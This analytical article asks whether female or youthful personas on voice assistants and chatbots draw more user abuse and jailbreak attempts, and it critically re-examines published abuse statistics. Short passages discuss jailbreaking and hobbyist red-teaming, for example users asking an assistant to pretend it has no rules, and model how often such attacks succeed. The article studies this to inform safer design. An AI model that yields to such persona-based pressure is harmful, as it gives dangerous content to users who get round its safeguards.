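# Do gendered or youthful assistant personas invite abuse and adversarial targeting?

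## The claim and what would make it true

Voice assistants and chatbots usually have a persona, which is the character they present through their name, voice, appearance, manner and stated background. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's now-discontinued Cortana launched with female names and, in most countries, female voices. Other companies sell companion bots, which are chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play that may have a face, an age and a life story. A persona cue is a single feature, such as a pronoun or a picture, from which users infer gender or age.

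For about a decade, critics have argued that some personas invite mistreatment, usually citing the young woman who takes orders. In the security version of the claim, a feminine or youthful persona attracts more attempts to make an assistant break its rules, or makes those attempts more likely to succeed. The evidence on gender and sexual talk is the oldest and most direct. There is much less evidence on apparent age and on how attackers pick their targets.

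### The Quartz test and the UNESCO report

In 2017 Leah Fessler, a writer at the news site Quartz, tested how Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home responded to sexual harassment. Using a definition of harassment from the Linguistic Society of America, Fessler directed insults, sexual comments and sexual demands at each device, then repeated them to see whether the replies became firmer, which they mostly did not. The assistants usually evaded the remark, sometimes responded with thanks or flirtation, and rarely objected. Siri's first reply to "You're a bitch" was "I'd blush if I could." Siri answered "Stop" to remarks like "You're hot" only after eight in a row, and Fessler checked that repetition alone was not the trigger by repeatedly telling Siri that it was a giraffe. Cortana was the most resistant of the four, answering "Nope" to a request for sex. Google Home was the least resistant,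 largely because it failed to understand most of what Fessler said.

Fessler argued that companies choose female voices because customers like them, and that customers then learn from the assistants' evasive replies that harassment is acceptable. Fessler concluded that the companies had a duty to script refusals.

The EQUALS Skills Coalition used Siri's reply as the title of *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), which it produced with the German government and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. Most of the publication is about the shortage of women with digital skills, but one of the two "think pieces" accompanying the main policy paper is about voice assistants. It argues that most assistants sound female and carry out commands whatever the user's tone. According to a passage in Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases*, this signals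 that women are "obliging, docile and eager-to-please helpers", and so reinforces the belief that women tolerate poor treatment. UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default, explore genderless voices and program assistants to discourage sexist insults. It cited Kasisto's chatbot Kai as a good example, because Kai tells users that it is a genderless robot and asks them to stop if they harass it.

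That is mainly a claim about how people come to see women. Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director for gender equality, also made a claim about how users behave, saying in UN News' *Are robots sexist?* that the assistants' "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices".

The evidence behind that sentence looks slight. UNESCO relied on the Quartz test for the assistants' replies, as a quotation in Scroll.in's *Digital voice assistants like Siri and Alexa encourage gender bias* shows. Its evidence for users' conduct was two remarks from industry, which Samuel quotes in *Alexa, are you making me sexist?*. A Cortana writer recalled that many early questions were about the assistant's sex life, and Robin Labs, which makes assistants for drivers, said that at least 5% of interactions were sexually explicit. Fessler had already used both remarks, so UNESCO and Fessler share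 one small body of evidence, which includes no comparison of female and male assistants. Some later accounts miss this gap. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, states that feminized chatbots "are often harassed", which is probably true but doesn't show whether masculine ones are harassed less.

The effect of age is even harder to isolate. The EQUALS Skills Coalition describes the assistants as "projected as young women", so they combined cues of youth and gender. Even a solid finding that users abuse Siri more than an older-sounding male assistant would not show which cue caused the difference.

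### Four users

Abuse means insults, threats, slurs or sexual harassment that a user directs at the assistant. Sexual talk is any sexual content from the user, whether it is hostile, playful or what the product is for. Adversarial targeting means deliberate attempts to make an assistant break its rules or embarrass its maker. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model give a response that its safeguards should prevent. The glossary of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), has nearly the same definition. These categories overlap, and the people who do these things have quite different aims.

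A user who swears at an assistant because a timer failed to go off is being abusive, but the cause is the failed timer, and the same user might well have sworn at a kitchen clock. In a real case, Fessler's cousin shouted an obscenity at a new Alexa device that had played the wrong song. The obscenity was sexual, so a count based on vocabulary would include it as sexual harassment.

Propositioning an assistant is sexual talk, but whether it is also abuse depends on the wording and the product. On a companion bot with a romantic storyline, for example, a proposition is ordinary use.

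Someone else may ask the assistant to insult its maker, or to pretend that it has no rules, to see what happens. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who did this in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared. They describe the activity as "limit-seeking" and "non-malicious", motivated mainly by curiosity and fun, and partly by concern about the harms of language models. Later interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) add other reasons for studying such attacks, including competitions and the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. None of these motives obviously depends on a voice or a name. People published jailbreaks for ChatGPT almost at once, though its name suggests neither a woman nor a man, so a gendered persona isn't necessary for adversarial targeting, but it could still increase it.

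The last user wants instructions for something dangerous and is interested in the character only as a means of getting them. This user will play along with a naive young persona if that works, and will switch to another product if the instructions are easier to get there.

These people are hard to tell apart from transcripts alone. Samuel spent ten minutes insulting Siri for an article and then apologised to it. A count of abusive messages would include those insults and all of Fessler's test. The term "red-teaming" adds to the confusion, because it usually means authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, but Inie and colleagues use it for hobbyists acting without authorisation.

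### What "invite" could mean

The claim that a persona invites abuse or attack may be about users' behavior. On this reading, the persona raises the attempt rate, which is the share of conversations in which a user abuses or attacks the assistant.

The claim may instead mean that the persona raises the success rate, the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden response. This is a claim about the model. Operators usually write a persona into the system prompt, their standing instructions to the model, and the model processes those instructions together with whatever the user types. Changing the persona therefore changes the model's input, which could alter how readily the model refuses even if no user cared about the persona.

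The complaint may instead be that the assistant's replies to the first remark encourage the user to go on. Fessler and UNESCO seem to have been most concerned with this.

Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the others. *The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning* summarises experiments in which people sent more sexual remarks to a female chat character than to a male one. Such experiments measure users' attempts but don't test the model's safeguards. Running the same list of jailbreaks against two personas tests only the model, because the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance.

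The Quartz test addresses only half of the claim about encouragement. Fessler showed that the replies were soft, but the test couldn't show whether soft replies make people continue, because Fessler was following a script and would have delivered the next insult regardless. The test also gives a reason to consider tone separately from gender. All four assistants had female voices, yet their replies ranged from Siri's flirtation to Cortana's "Nope". Writers can give a female character a blunt refusal, and they could presumably give a male character a coy joke.

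### Counting successful attacks

For jailbreaks, the attempt rate and the success rate combine by multiplication:

successful attacks = conversations × attempt rate × success rate

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the parts interact.

| Assistant | Conversations | Attempt rate | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 1,000,000 | 1% | 5% | 500 |
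| Persona that draws more attacks | 1,000,000 | 2% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Persona that draws more attacks, fewer of which work | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2% | 400 |

In the last row, the persona attracts twice as many attacks as the plain assistant but fewer successful ones. With attempts doubled, the operator breaks even at a success rate of 2.5% and is better off on this measure at any lower rate.

Such a drop in the success rate could come from a change in who is attacking rather than from better safeguards. A persona that tempts many casual users to attack it would draw more clumsy attempts, which would lower the average. Skill does seem to matter. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 participants in which people without special training could jailbreak models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. The model may therefore be as easy for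 an expert to break as before.

The formula also assumes one attack in each attacked conversation. If users try three times on average, and each try has the same 5% chance, the plain assistant's 10,000 attacked conversations yield 1,500 successes instead of 500. A persona whose replies encourage people to keep trying could therefore triple the number of successes without changing the attempt rate or the success rate.

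The last term doesn't apply to insults and harassment. A user can insult a model no matter how it responds, so the number of abusive conversations is the number of conversations × the attempt rate, and even a model with perfect safeguards could receive a great deal of abuse.

### What a causal test needs

To show that a persona raises the attempt rate, a researcher has to assign personas to users at random and keep everything else the same, including the assistant's abilities and replies, the tasks, and how attempts are counted. Comparing existing products can't show this. Siri and Google Home, for example, differed in how much they understood as well as in name and voice, and people have more reason to swear at an assistant that misunderstands them.

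Meyer and Cukier (2006), in *Assessing the Attack Threat due to IRC Channels*, came close to such a test partly by accident. They placed automated accounts in Internet Relay Chat rooms, an early form of group chat. The accounts that simulated conversation did not attract more threats than the silent ones, contrary to the pair's expectation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gender bias discovery was accidental*, the names were random at first, but the pair rebuilt the study with equal numbers of female, male and ambiguous names after Meyer noticed that one account with a female name had a log file many times larger than the others.

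Salon (2006) reports that accounts with female names received about 100 malicious messages a day, compared with 4 for male names and 25 for ambiguous ones. The University of Maryland's *Study Finds Female-Name Chat Users Get 25 Times More Malicious Messages* gives a higher female average, 163, and applies the factor of 25 to both male and ambiguous names, which does not fit Salon's figure for ambiguous names. Because the researchers assigned the names, the gap cannot come from the kind of person who picks a female name.

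This result does not carry over directly to assistants. The senders presumably believed they were writing to people, and they could choose among many visible names, whereas someone alone with a smart speaker has at most one target. A sender who passes over "Michael" to write to "Melissa" lowers the count for male names and raises the count for female names, so this kind of study can produce a larger ratio than a test in which each user meets a single persona.

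Without random assignment, a difference in abuse between personas may be a selection effect, meaning that it arises because different users choose different personas and not because the persona changes anyone's behaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 users will abuse any assistant, whatever its voice. If 80 of them pick the female voice and 20 pick the male voice, while the other 900 users split evenly, about 15% of the female voice's users are abusive and about 4% of the male voice's, even though the voice changed nobody's behaviour. If the company had assigned voices at random, both figures would have been near 10%.

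Selection can just as easily hide an effect, if the users most prone to abuse prefer the male voice. It occurs even when people barely choose, because those who change a default probably differ from those who keep it. Fessler, for example, kept a British woman's voice on Siri partly out of laziness and partly from liking it. UNESCO wanted to end the female default, but if companies replaced it with a free choice of voice, such comparisons would be harder to interpret.

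The success rate is easier to test because it requires no users. An evaluator can send identical attacks to the same model under different system prompts. Testing encouragement requires users again, but the evaluator would keep the persona fixed, assign replies at random, and record what each user says next. Ordinary logs would be misleading here. Siri told people to stop only after eight repetitions, so only the most persistent users heard "Stop", and someone reading the logs naively would conclude that the firm reply caused their persistence.

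## How much abuse assistants receive, and how it is counted

Published estimates of how much abuse assistants receive range from under 1% to 50%. Two of the highest appear in a January 2026 article by Ramona Vijeyarasa of the University of Technology Sydney, who cites one study for the claim that "up to 50%" of exchanges are verbally abusive and another for a range of 10% to 44%. Much of the variation arises because researchers counted different things and studied different users' conversations.

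The rate of abuse can differ tenfold depending on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain ten user messages each, and 100 of those 10,000 messages are abusive. The rate per message is 1%. If every abusive message falls in a different conversation, 10% of conversations contain abuse, but if they all fall in the same ten conversations, only 1% do. If one person held all ten, the share of users who were abusive could be smaller still. The rates per message, conversation and user can all be correct for the same log, but readers can't tell which one a percentage of "interactions" refers to.

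### Jabberwacky and the Alexa Prize

One of the older figures comes from Jabberwacky, an entertainment chatbot that anyone could talk to anonymously on the web. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, analysed the vocabulary of its conversations. They found that 10% of word stems (words reduced to their base form) were abusive, which does not mean that one conversation in ten was abusive. They also found that about 11% of the sample was about hard-core sex. Tysome, who covered the work for Times Higher Education, reports this second figure as a share of conversations.

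Jabberwacky did little to prompt the sexual talk. Tysome notes that its programming avoided sexual terms, and De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, reproduces an exchange in which a user opens with obscenities. The bot objects to the rudeness and asks whether the user likes cake, but the user continues with a long pornographic monologue. However, these users had gone to a website to see what a chatbot would do, and De Angeli and Brahnam found that they also tested its intelligence and pressed it on whether it was human. Their behaviour is a poor guide to how people act when they ask a phone for a train time.

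In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser estimated that users said something sexually explicit in 4% of 360,000 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams build chatbots that Amazon makes available to its American customers. They called this a rough estimate, based on how many times a keyword search picked up such messages. If the count included every explicit message, a conversation with five of them counted five times, and the true share of conversations was below 4%. Cercas Curry and Rieser considered their result in line with the Jabberwacky figure, although it is about a third as high.

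New Statesman (2021) later reported, in an article about Cercas Curry's work in the competition, that about 5% of interactions with Alexa were abusive. The figure probably refers to the student-built chatbots that people reached through Alexa, not to Amazon's own assistant. If it is a rounded version of the same estimate, "sexually explicit" was also changed to "abusive".

That substitution matters because not all sexual talk is abuse. The definition of harassment that Cercas Curry and Rieser used even covers questions like "What is your gender?", though they acknowledge that people often don't see such questions as harassment. A child's question to Alexa about whether it is a girl would count. Labelling a whole log by that definition would produce a much higher count of harassment than including only hostile messages.

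### How a keyword search can inflate a rate

A keyword search goes wrong in two ways. It flags harmless messages, which lowers its precision (the share of flagged items that really are offensive), and it misses offensive ones, which lowers its recall (the share of offensive items that it finds). Cercas Curry and Rieser checked their profanity filter against 1,000 hand-labelled dialogues and measured a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.78. The correction for both errors is:

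true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

For a flagged rate of 4%, this gives 4% × 0.88 ÷ 0.78, or about 4.5%. The filter looked for profanity in general, so the correction is only a rough guide for sexual messages, but it suggests that the two errors nearly cancelled out.

The distortion is much larger when researchers use the search to choose which conversations to read. Suppose an invented log of 10,000 conversations contains 400 abusive ones. A search with the same precision and recall would flag 355 conversations, of which 312 are abusive and 43 are harmless. Anyone who reads only the flagged conversations will find abuse in 88% of them, while the rate in the whole log is 4%.

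A researcher who wants a more balanced set might combine 300 flagged conversations with 300 drawn at random from the whole log. About 264 of the flagged conversations and 12 of the random ones will be abusive. Even with every label correct, the combined set is 46% abusive (276 of 600), while the rate in the whole log is 4%.

To recover the true rate, the researcher has to know what share of the log the search flagged and read a sample of the unflagged conversations. Here the search flagged 3.55% of the log, and 88% of those conversations are abusive. It missed 88 abusive conversations, which are about 0.9% of the remaining 96.45%. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the log gives 3.1% + 0.9%, which equals the true rate of 4%.

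Keyword samples work well when a study needs examples of abuse rather than a measure of how common it is. *Let's Change the Subject* (2019) used a keyword search of 600,000 conversations to collect abusive remarks, so that crowd workers could judge possible replies to them. The share of abuse in such a collection would be misleading if quoted as the rate in ordinary use.

Selecting people has the same effect as selecting conversations. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online, and 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, a category that included swearing, dismissing the bot and trying to jailbreak it. The rate fell from 29% in a first wave of conversations to 11% in a second, for which the researchers had changed the chatbots' approach. The 29% and 11% figures exclude people who never answered the opening question, and counting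 those people would have lowered both rates.

### Where the 44% and the 50% come from

Vijeyarasa's two figures probably did not come from the studies that the article credits. InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* places the "up to 50%" study in the Journal of Development Policy and Practice. The article there that fits is Gupta and Chhabria's *Allusions of Dystopian Technocultures* (2026), which seems to have appeared online in 2025. Its abstract describes an analysis of how AI in sex work and care work affects women, but does not mention chat logs or a rate of abuse.

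Siegel, writing on Bentley University's website, had already attributed a similar figure, "10%-50%", to Sheryl Brahnam, the co-author of the Jabberwacky study. If she is the source, the figure may date back to the chatbots of the 2000s.

The 2020 study cited for the "10% to 44%" range is most likely an experiment on how assistants should respond to abuse. Its researchers assigned participants a type of abuse, had them talk to three assistants in turn, and asked how guilty, angry and ashamed they felt. The experiment cannot show how often people abuse assistants of their own accord, so the range presumably comes from earlier work that the study cites.

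Writing that a 2025 study "found" that half of the exchanges were abusive implies a recent measurement, and there is no sign of one, though there may well be some sample with that rate. "Up to" adds to the problem because it gives the rate for the most extreme sample and leaves out the typical one. Neither figure comes with enough detail to rule out keyword sampling, though nothing shows that either arose from it.

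### Bradesco's 95,000 messages

Vijeyarasa also cites the Brazilian bank Bradesco, whose female chatbot BIA reportedly received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year. But the bank claimed around 95,000 "offensive and sexually harassing messages" in 2020, according to Beatrys and Peruzzo's *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?* (2025), and Sanche's *Comunicação e ações de combate à violência a mulher* (2024) lists insults as well as sexual invitations among them. Nobody seems to have published how many were sexual.

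Bradesco's *Relatório Integrado* for 2020 lists 426.3 million interactions with BIA that year, a total these accounts leave out. Dividing the number of offensive messages by that total gives 0.022%, or about one offensive message for every 4,500 interactions.

That figure is a ratio rather than a true rate, because Bradesco does not define "interaction". If the bank counted BIA's replies as well as customers' messages, the share of customers' messages that were abusive would be about twice as high. If an interaction is a whole conversation, the share would be lower. It is also unclear how the bank detected abuse, and a crude word list would miss much of it. But even if the bank missed nine abusive messages out of ten, the true ratio would be only about 0.2%. It is probably so low because people open a banking app to do their banking.

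Publicity also affects raw counts. In April 2021 Bradesco began an advertising campaign about the harassment and gave BIA firmer replies. The campaign's entry at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival, claims 70,000% more interactions and 513,180 offensive messages. The percentage cannot refer to BIA's whole traffic, since 70,000% more than 426 million would be about 300 billion. The number of offensive messages is more than five times the count for 2020. Many of them may have come from people who had seen the advertisement and wanted to try out the new replies, so the increase is weak evidence that BIA's regular customers became more abusive.

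### Counts for language models

Companies that run assistants could settle much of this from their own logs, but they publish little. Lima and Morisseau (2025) say the extent of abuse is unclear because there is too little data on user interactions. The most detailed public count for large language models is in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026). It covers 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. Most of the conversations took place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They date from April to August 2023, so they predate today's assistants.

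Zeng and colleagues used a list of word patterns to detect insults, threats, jailbreaks and similar messages, and OpenAI's moderation tool to detect toxic content. At least one of the two flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations.

Most of the messages flagged by the word list and the moderation tool were not abuse of the assistant. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages, and one of the researchers rechecked some of its labels. Only 9 of 78 messages flagged for profanity (11.5%) were hostile speech addressed to the assistant. The rest fell into categories such as fiction, quotation and code. The moderation tool did no better. Of 223 messages that it flagged for harassment or hate but the word list did not flag, 18 were aimed at the assistant, and most of the others asked the model to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. After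 correcting a narrower count for these false alarms, the researchers estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant.

The 0.90% still includes more than abuse in the ordinary sense. About half of the genuine cases from the word list were jailbreaks, other kinds of pressure, or sexual solicitation. Many were also copies, since the 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 distinct texts. On the other hand, the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the cases that both detectors missed. Of 29 unflagged messages the researchers checked, 4 belonged in the broad category, which includes requests for toxic content. That sample is too small to give a rate, but it suggests that the detectors missed a lot.

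Here are the main figures together.

| Source | Figure | Share of what | System and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Angeli and Brahnam | 10% | Word stems that were abusive | Jabberwacky, published 2008 |
| De Angeli and Brahnam | About 11% | Conversations about hard-core sex | Jabberwacky, published 2008 |
| Cercas Curry and Rieser | About 4% | Conversations with sexually explicit messages | Alexa Prize chatbot, published 2018 |
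| Vijeyarasa | 10% to 44% | Unclear | Unclear, cited to a 2020 study |
| Vijeyarasa | Up to 50% | "Exchanges" | Unclear, cited to a 2025 study |
| Bradesco | About 0.02% | Offensive messages per interaction | BIA, 2020 |
| *Taming Toxic Talk* | 21% | Conversations with trolling or hostility | Chatbots for people who had posted toxic comments, published 2026 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 4.96% | User messages flagged by either detector | 25 language models, 2023 |
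| Zeng and colleagues | 0.90% | User messages mistreating the assistant, after correction | 25 language models, 2023 |

Sexual content allows the closest comparison between old and new systems. The moderation tool flagged 2.58% of the messages to language models as sexual. Conversations averaged fewer than two user messages each, so at most about 5% of conversations can have contained a flagged message. That is close to the Alexa Prize estimate and less than half of the Jabberwacky figure. But the three audiences were very different, and the moderation tool also flags erotica that users request, so these figures don't show that people have become more restrained.

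Companion bots are even harder to compare. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) applied OpenAI's moderation tool to companion-bot dialogues that users had posted online, and found that users usually introduced the harmful content before the bot did. Because users chose which dialogues to post, the sample can't show how common such content is in ordinary use. The paper also counts sexual content as harmful, so its figures cover more than abuse.

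Rates can differ widely between models even when the detector and the period are the same. Among the 24 models with enough conversations in Zeng and colleagues' data, the moderation tool flagged harassment in anywhere from 0.54% of conversations (claude-1) to 7.21% (fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model). Most of that gap was present before the model had replied. Across models, harassment rates ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% in users' first messages and from 0.34% to 2.26% in messages that followed a reply.

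Zeng and colleagues conclude that the differences are mainly a selection effect, because each model attracts different users. They add that the data do not show which users chose their model, so some people may have tailored their prompts to a model they knew. Either way, a thirteenfold gap appeared on largely the same website without anyone varying a persona.

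## Female, male and ungendered personas compared

A persona could change how much abuse an assistant receives or what kind, so a comparison needs to count both total abuse and each type of abuse. Suppose a female and a male assistant each have 100 abusive conversations in every 10,000, and 60 of the female assistant's are sexual but only 20 of the male assistant's are. Users would then abuse the two equally often but sexually harass the female one three times as often.

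The share of abuse that is sexual can also mislead. Suppose the male assistant receives sexual abuse in 20 conversations and non-sexual abuse in 80. If engineers fix its worst faults and the non-sexual count falls to 20, the sexual share rises from a fifth to half, although the amount of sexual abuse hasn't changed. Few published comparisons give both counts.

### Nine chatterbots

Brahnam and De Angeli (2012), in *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, analysed the conversation logs of nine chatbots. Three had female human bodies, three had male human bodies, and one had a robot body. The other two had no body, but one presented as female and the other as male. To count sexual talk and insults, Brahnam and De Angeli compiled a dictionary of English sexual slang and derogatory terms.

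The female bots drew more sexual attention, both open and implied, and more swear words. Users also applied negative stereotypes to them more often than to the male bots. The difference seems to extend beyond sexual talk, although much English swearing is sexual, so the two counts are hard to separate. A bot's gender affected how people talked to it more than what they talked about. Brahnam and De Angeli also concluded that giving a bot a gender at all made users less inhibited.

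A dictionary flags words regardless of how they are used, as Zeng and colleagues found with their word list, so it can count harmless messages as abusive. This kind of error usually makes the relative difference between personas look smaller than it is. If 4% of messages to a female bot and 2% of messages to a male bot are abusive, and the dictionary wrongly flags another 4% of both, the measured rates are 8% and 6%. The female bot's rate then appears a third higher instead of twice as high.

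The small number of characters is a bigger limitation. A large log shows a lot about these particular bots, but only eight of them can be used to compare female and male characters in general. Even if all three female bots with bodies drew more sexual talk than all three male ones, differences unrelated to gender would produce that pattern by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to divide six bots into two groups of three. Adding the two bodiless bots lowers that chance to one in 70, but only if the separation is still perfect. A single female bot with flirtatious lines could account for much of the average. Users may also have picked the character they wanted to talk to, in which case part of the difference is a selection effect.

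### The 18%, 10% and 2% figures

One set of percentages has been repeated more widely than the 2012 study. UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), the Vijeyarasa article that also gave the 50% figure for abuse, claims that in "one 2023 experiment" 18% of interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male embodiment and 2% for a non-gendered robot. Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* republished the claim. A speaker on the podcast Allan Boyd Talks to Experts About Things then repeated it with two changes, referring to a female voice instead of a female body and to "some kind of sexual abuse language" instead of a focus on sex.

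None of the three names the experiment. The figures most likely come from De Angeli and Brahnam's work in the 2000s. De Angeli later cited their May 2006 workshop paper, *Sex stereotypes and conversational agents*, as evidence that harassment is frequent when an agent has a female body. Their 2012 study has the same unusual set of conditions as the supposed 2023 experiment: female bodies, male bodies and a robot. Someone writing in 2023 may have quoted the older numbers, which would explain the date. This evidence is circumstantial, but no 2023 experiment with these results seems to exist.

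If the attribution is right, the figures describe chatterbots from about twenty years ago. They would come from logs, like the 2012 results, so "experiment" would wrongly suggest that someone had assigned users to characters at random. The podcast would also be wrong about voice.

Sexual talk was eight percentage points more common with the female body than with the male body, and eight points more common with the male body than with the robot. Taken at face value, this means that giving the robot a man's body would increase sexual talk by as many points as changing the man into a woman, so the figures support the usual argument less than they seem to. They also cover only sexual talk, some of which may have been playful, and don't measure total abuse. Users could have insulted the robot more than either of the others.

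The retellings also omit the number of conversations. If there were 50 per character, 18% and 10% would be nine conversations and five, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If there were 500, they would be 90 and 50, and chance would be a poor explanation.

### ConvAbuse

The most detailed public comparison does not include a male bot. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected messages that real users had sent to three systems, mainly to help others build better abuse detectors. Alana was a student-built chatbot in the Alexa Prize. CarbonBot was built to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to pay for carbon offsets for their flights. ELIZA was a version of a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist by asking open questions.

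| | Alana | CarbonBot | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender cues | Female name and voice | None | Female-sounding name |
| Users' messages | Spoken | Typed | Typed |
| Period | April 2017 to November 2018 | October 2019 to December 2020 | December 2002 to November 2007 |
| Messages labelled | 2,652 | 1,515 | 2,670 |
| How the researchers chose them | Sampling by keyword | All messages | Sampling by keyword |
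| Ratings that marked abuse | 27.2% | 6.7% | 21.2% |

Eight gender studies students, six women and two non-binary people, labelled the 6,837 messages. At least three students rated each message after reading the bot's previous remark and the exchange before that. They used a scale from 1 (harmless) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (incitement to hatred or violence), and also recorded the type of abuse and its target. Their agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 on whether a message was abusive and 0.84 on whether it was sexual harassment. They agreed less on sexism (0.63), partly because some of them considered all sexual harassment sexist.

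About 20% of the 20,710 ratings marked a message as abusive, and 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system. In one Twitter dataset that the researchers examined, less than half of the abuse was aimed at the person the writer was talking to. Sexual harassment made up 39.65% of the abuse against the system and others, sexism 19.44% and insults to intelligence 12.41%. Sexual harassment and sexism together covered about half of the abuse, because the students also considered 47% of the sexist examples to be sexual harassment.

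Alana drew significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than CarbonBot or ELIZA, which both drew more insults to intelligence and more general abuse. Cercas Curry and colleagues checked the difference with a chi-square test, which measures how far counts depart from what chance would produce. The result was 67.69 for Alana against CarbonBot and 181.72 for Alana against ELIZA. Anything above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level.

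The sample sizes in those tests, 2,505 and 3,914, are close to the calculated numbers of abusive ratings for each pair of bots, about 2,470 and 3,880. So the tests appear to compare the kinds of abuse each bot received, not the amount. They show that a larger share of the abuse Alana received was sexual or sexist, but they don't establish that Alana's users were abusive more often.

Counting ratings also overstates the certainty, because three students' labels for the same message are not independent observations. Dividing both results by three roughly corrects for this and leaves about 23 and 61, still far above the threshold. Messages from the same user are not independent either, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

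Gender is only one of several possible explanations. Many of CarbonBot's conversations seem to have been with climate change deniers looking for a confrontation, so one would expect a lot of general abuse. ELIZA follows simple rules and asks questions like "Why do you say your god?", which gives users good reason to call it stupid. Each such insult lowers the sexual share of ELIZA's abuse, so Alana could have a larger sexual share even if users sexually harassed both bots at the same rate.

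The audiences also differed. Alana's users were Alexa customers in the United States who talked aloud to a device and knew the bot was a competition entry. ELIZA's were visitors to a research institute's website, and the last of them used it almost ten years before Alana's first conversation. CarbonBot told its users it was recording them for research, which may have restrained some of them.

The totals cannot be compared because the messages were sampled differently, as Cercas Curry and colleagues point out. Because abuse is rare, they grouped Alana's and ELIZA's conversations by how many sentences contained a term from two word lists, then drew messages from each group. They labelled all of CarbonBot's messages because there were so few. The 6.7% is therefore a real rate for CarbonBot, while the 27.2% and 21.2% depend on how many keyword-rich conversations went into the sample.

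The same procedure could also distort the sexual share. The researchers used one of the lists, a crowd-sourced collection of hate speech, partly to catch abuse of women, so it may have brought extra sexist messages into Alana's sample but not into CarbonBot's. The comparison with ELIZA avoids this problem because the researchers sampled both logs the same way.

The vocabulary of the abuse is another reason not to read too much into gendered words. "Bitch" was among the three most common words in the abusive messages to all three bots, including CarbonBot, which had no gender cue, so some users evidently use the word whatever they are talking to.

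### What a name, a voice and a body add

Users' abuse of ELIZA was less sexual than their abuse of Alana, even though ELIZA has a female-sounding name. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a name alone may not evoke strong gender stereotypes, but this is a guess, because the two bots differ in many other ways. Some visitors may have recognised ELIZA as a famous program and not thought of a woman. At least one did associate it with a woman, asking, "You are a woman, aren't you?", apparently turning ELIZA's own phrasing back on it.

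A name can greatly affect how much abuse it attracts when people think it belongs to a person. In Meyer and Cukier's chat room study, the name was the only gender cue, and female names drew about 25 times as many malicious messages as male ones. ELIZA's users, by contrast, knew they were typing to a program and could judge it by its replies.

A similar experiment tested voice, again with people who took the target for a human. Kuznekoff and Rose (2013), in *Communication in multiplayer gaming*, joined matches of the online shooting game Halo 3 and either played recorded phrases in a woman's or a man's voice or stayed silent. The female voice drew about three times as many negative comments as the male voice or silence. The silent matches show that the female voice increased hostility, rather than the male voice reducing it.

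Negative comments in a shooting game include plenty of abuse that isn't sexual, so the threefold difference is evidence about total hostility. It is far smaller than the 25-fold difference in the chat rooms. One likely reason is that the game put players into matches together, while people in the chat rooms could look through a list for a woman to harass. Someone talking to an assistant is closer to the player's position, so the threefold difference is a better starting point for assistants. It may still be too high, since a recorded voice in a match seems to belong to a rival or teammate who can be hurt.

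Neither experiment isolates the effect of an assistant's voice. Alana had both a female name and a female voice, and nobody tested the same bot with a male voice or in text only. The difference between Alana and ELIZA could come from the voice, from speaking instead of typing, or from something else.

*The effect of visual gender on abuse in conversation with ECAs* (Silvervarg, Raukola and colleagues, 2012) compared female, male and visually androgynous versions of a character in an educational maths game. (ECAs are embodied conversational agents, chatbots with a visible body.) According to *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022), users verbally abused the androgynous character less than the female one but more than the male one. The study measured verbal abuse as a whole, so it is one of the few studies of software characters to support a difference in total abuse and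 not only in the share that is sexual.

De Angeli wrote in 2009 that harassment appeared to be frequent whenever the agent had a human-looking female body. This claim rested partly on a study of adolescents talking to a female teaching agent. Because the study had no male character for comparison, it can't show that a male character would not have been harassed too.

Agents with female bodies also tend to differ from those with male bodies in ways other than gender. De Angeli observed that designers put more effort into making female agents attractive and realistic, and that users react to an agent's attractiveness and ethnicity as well as its gender. A comparison of existing female and male characters is therefore likely to partly measure the effect of attractiveness. To isolate gender, a researcher would need female and male characters that other people had rated as equally attractive and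 realistic, and about the same age.

### Where an ungendered persona falls

The evidence on ungendered personas is mixed. In the 18/10/2 figures, the robot attracts much less sexual talk than the male character, while Silvervarg and colleagues' androgynous character attracted more verbal abuse than the male one. Besides measuring different outcomes, the comparisons use different kinds of ungendered character. A robot has no gender and doesn't look human, whereas an androgynous figure still looks like a person, and users can decide whether it is a woman or a man.

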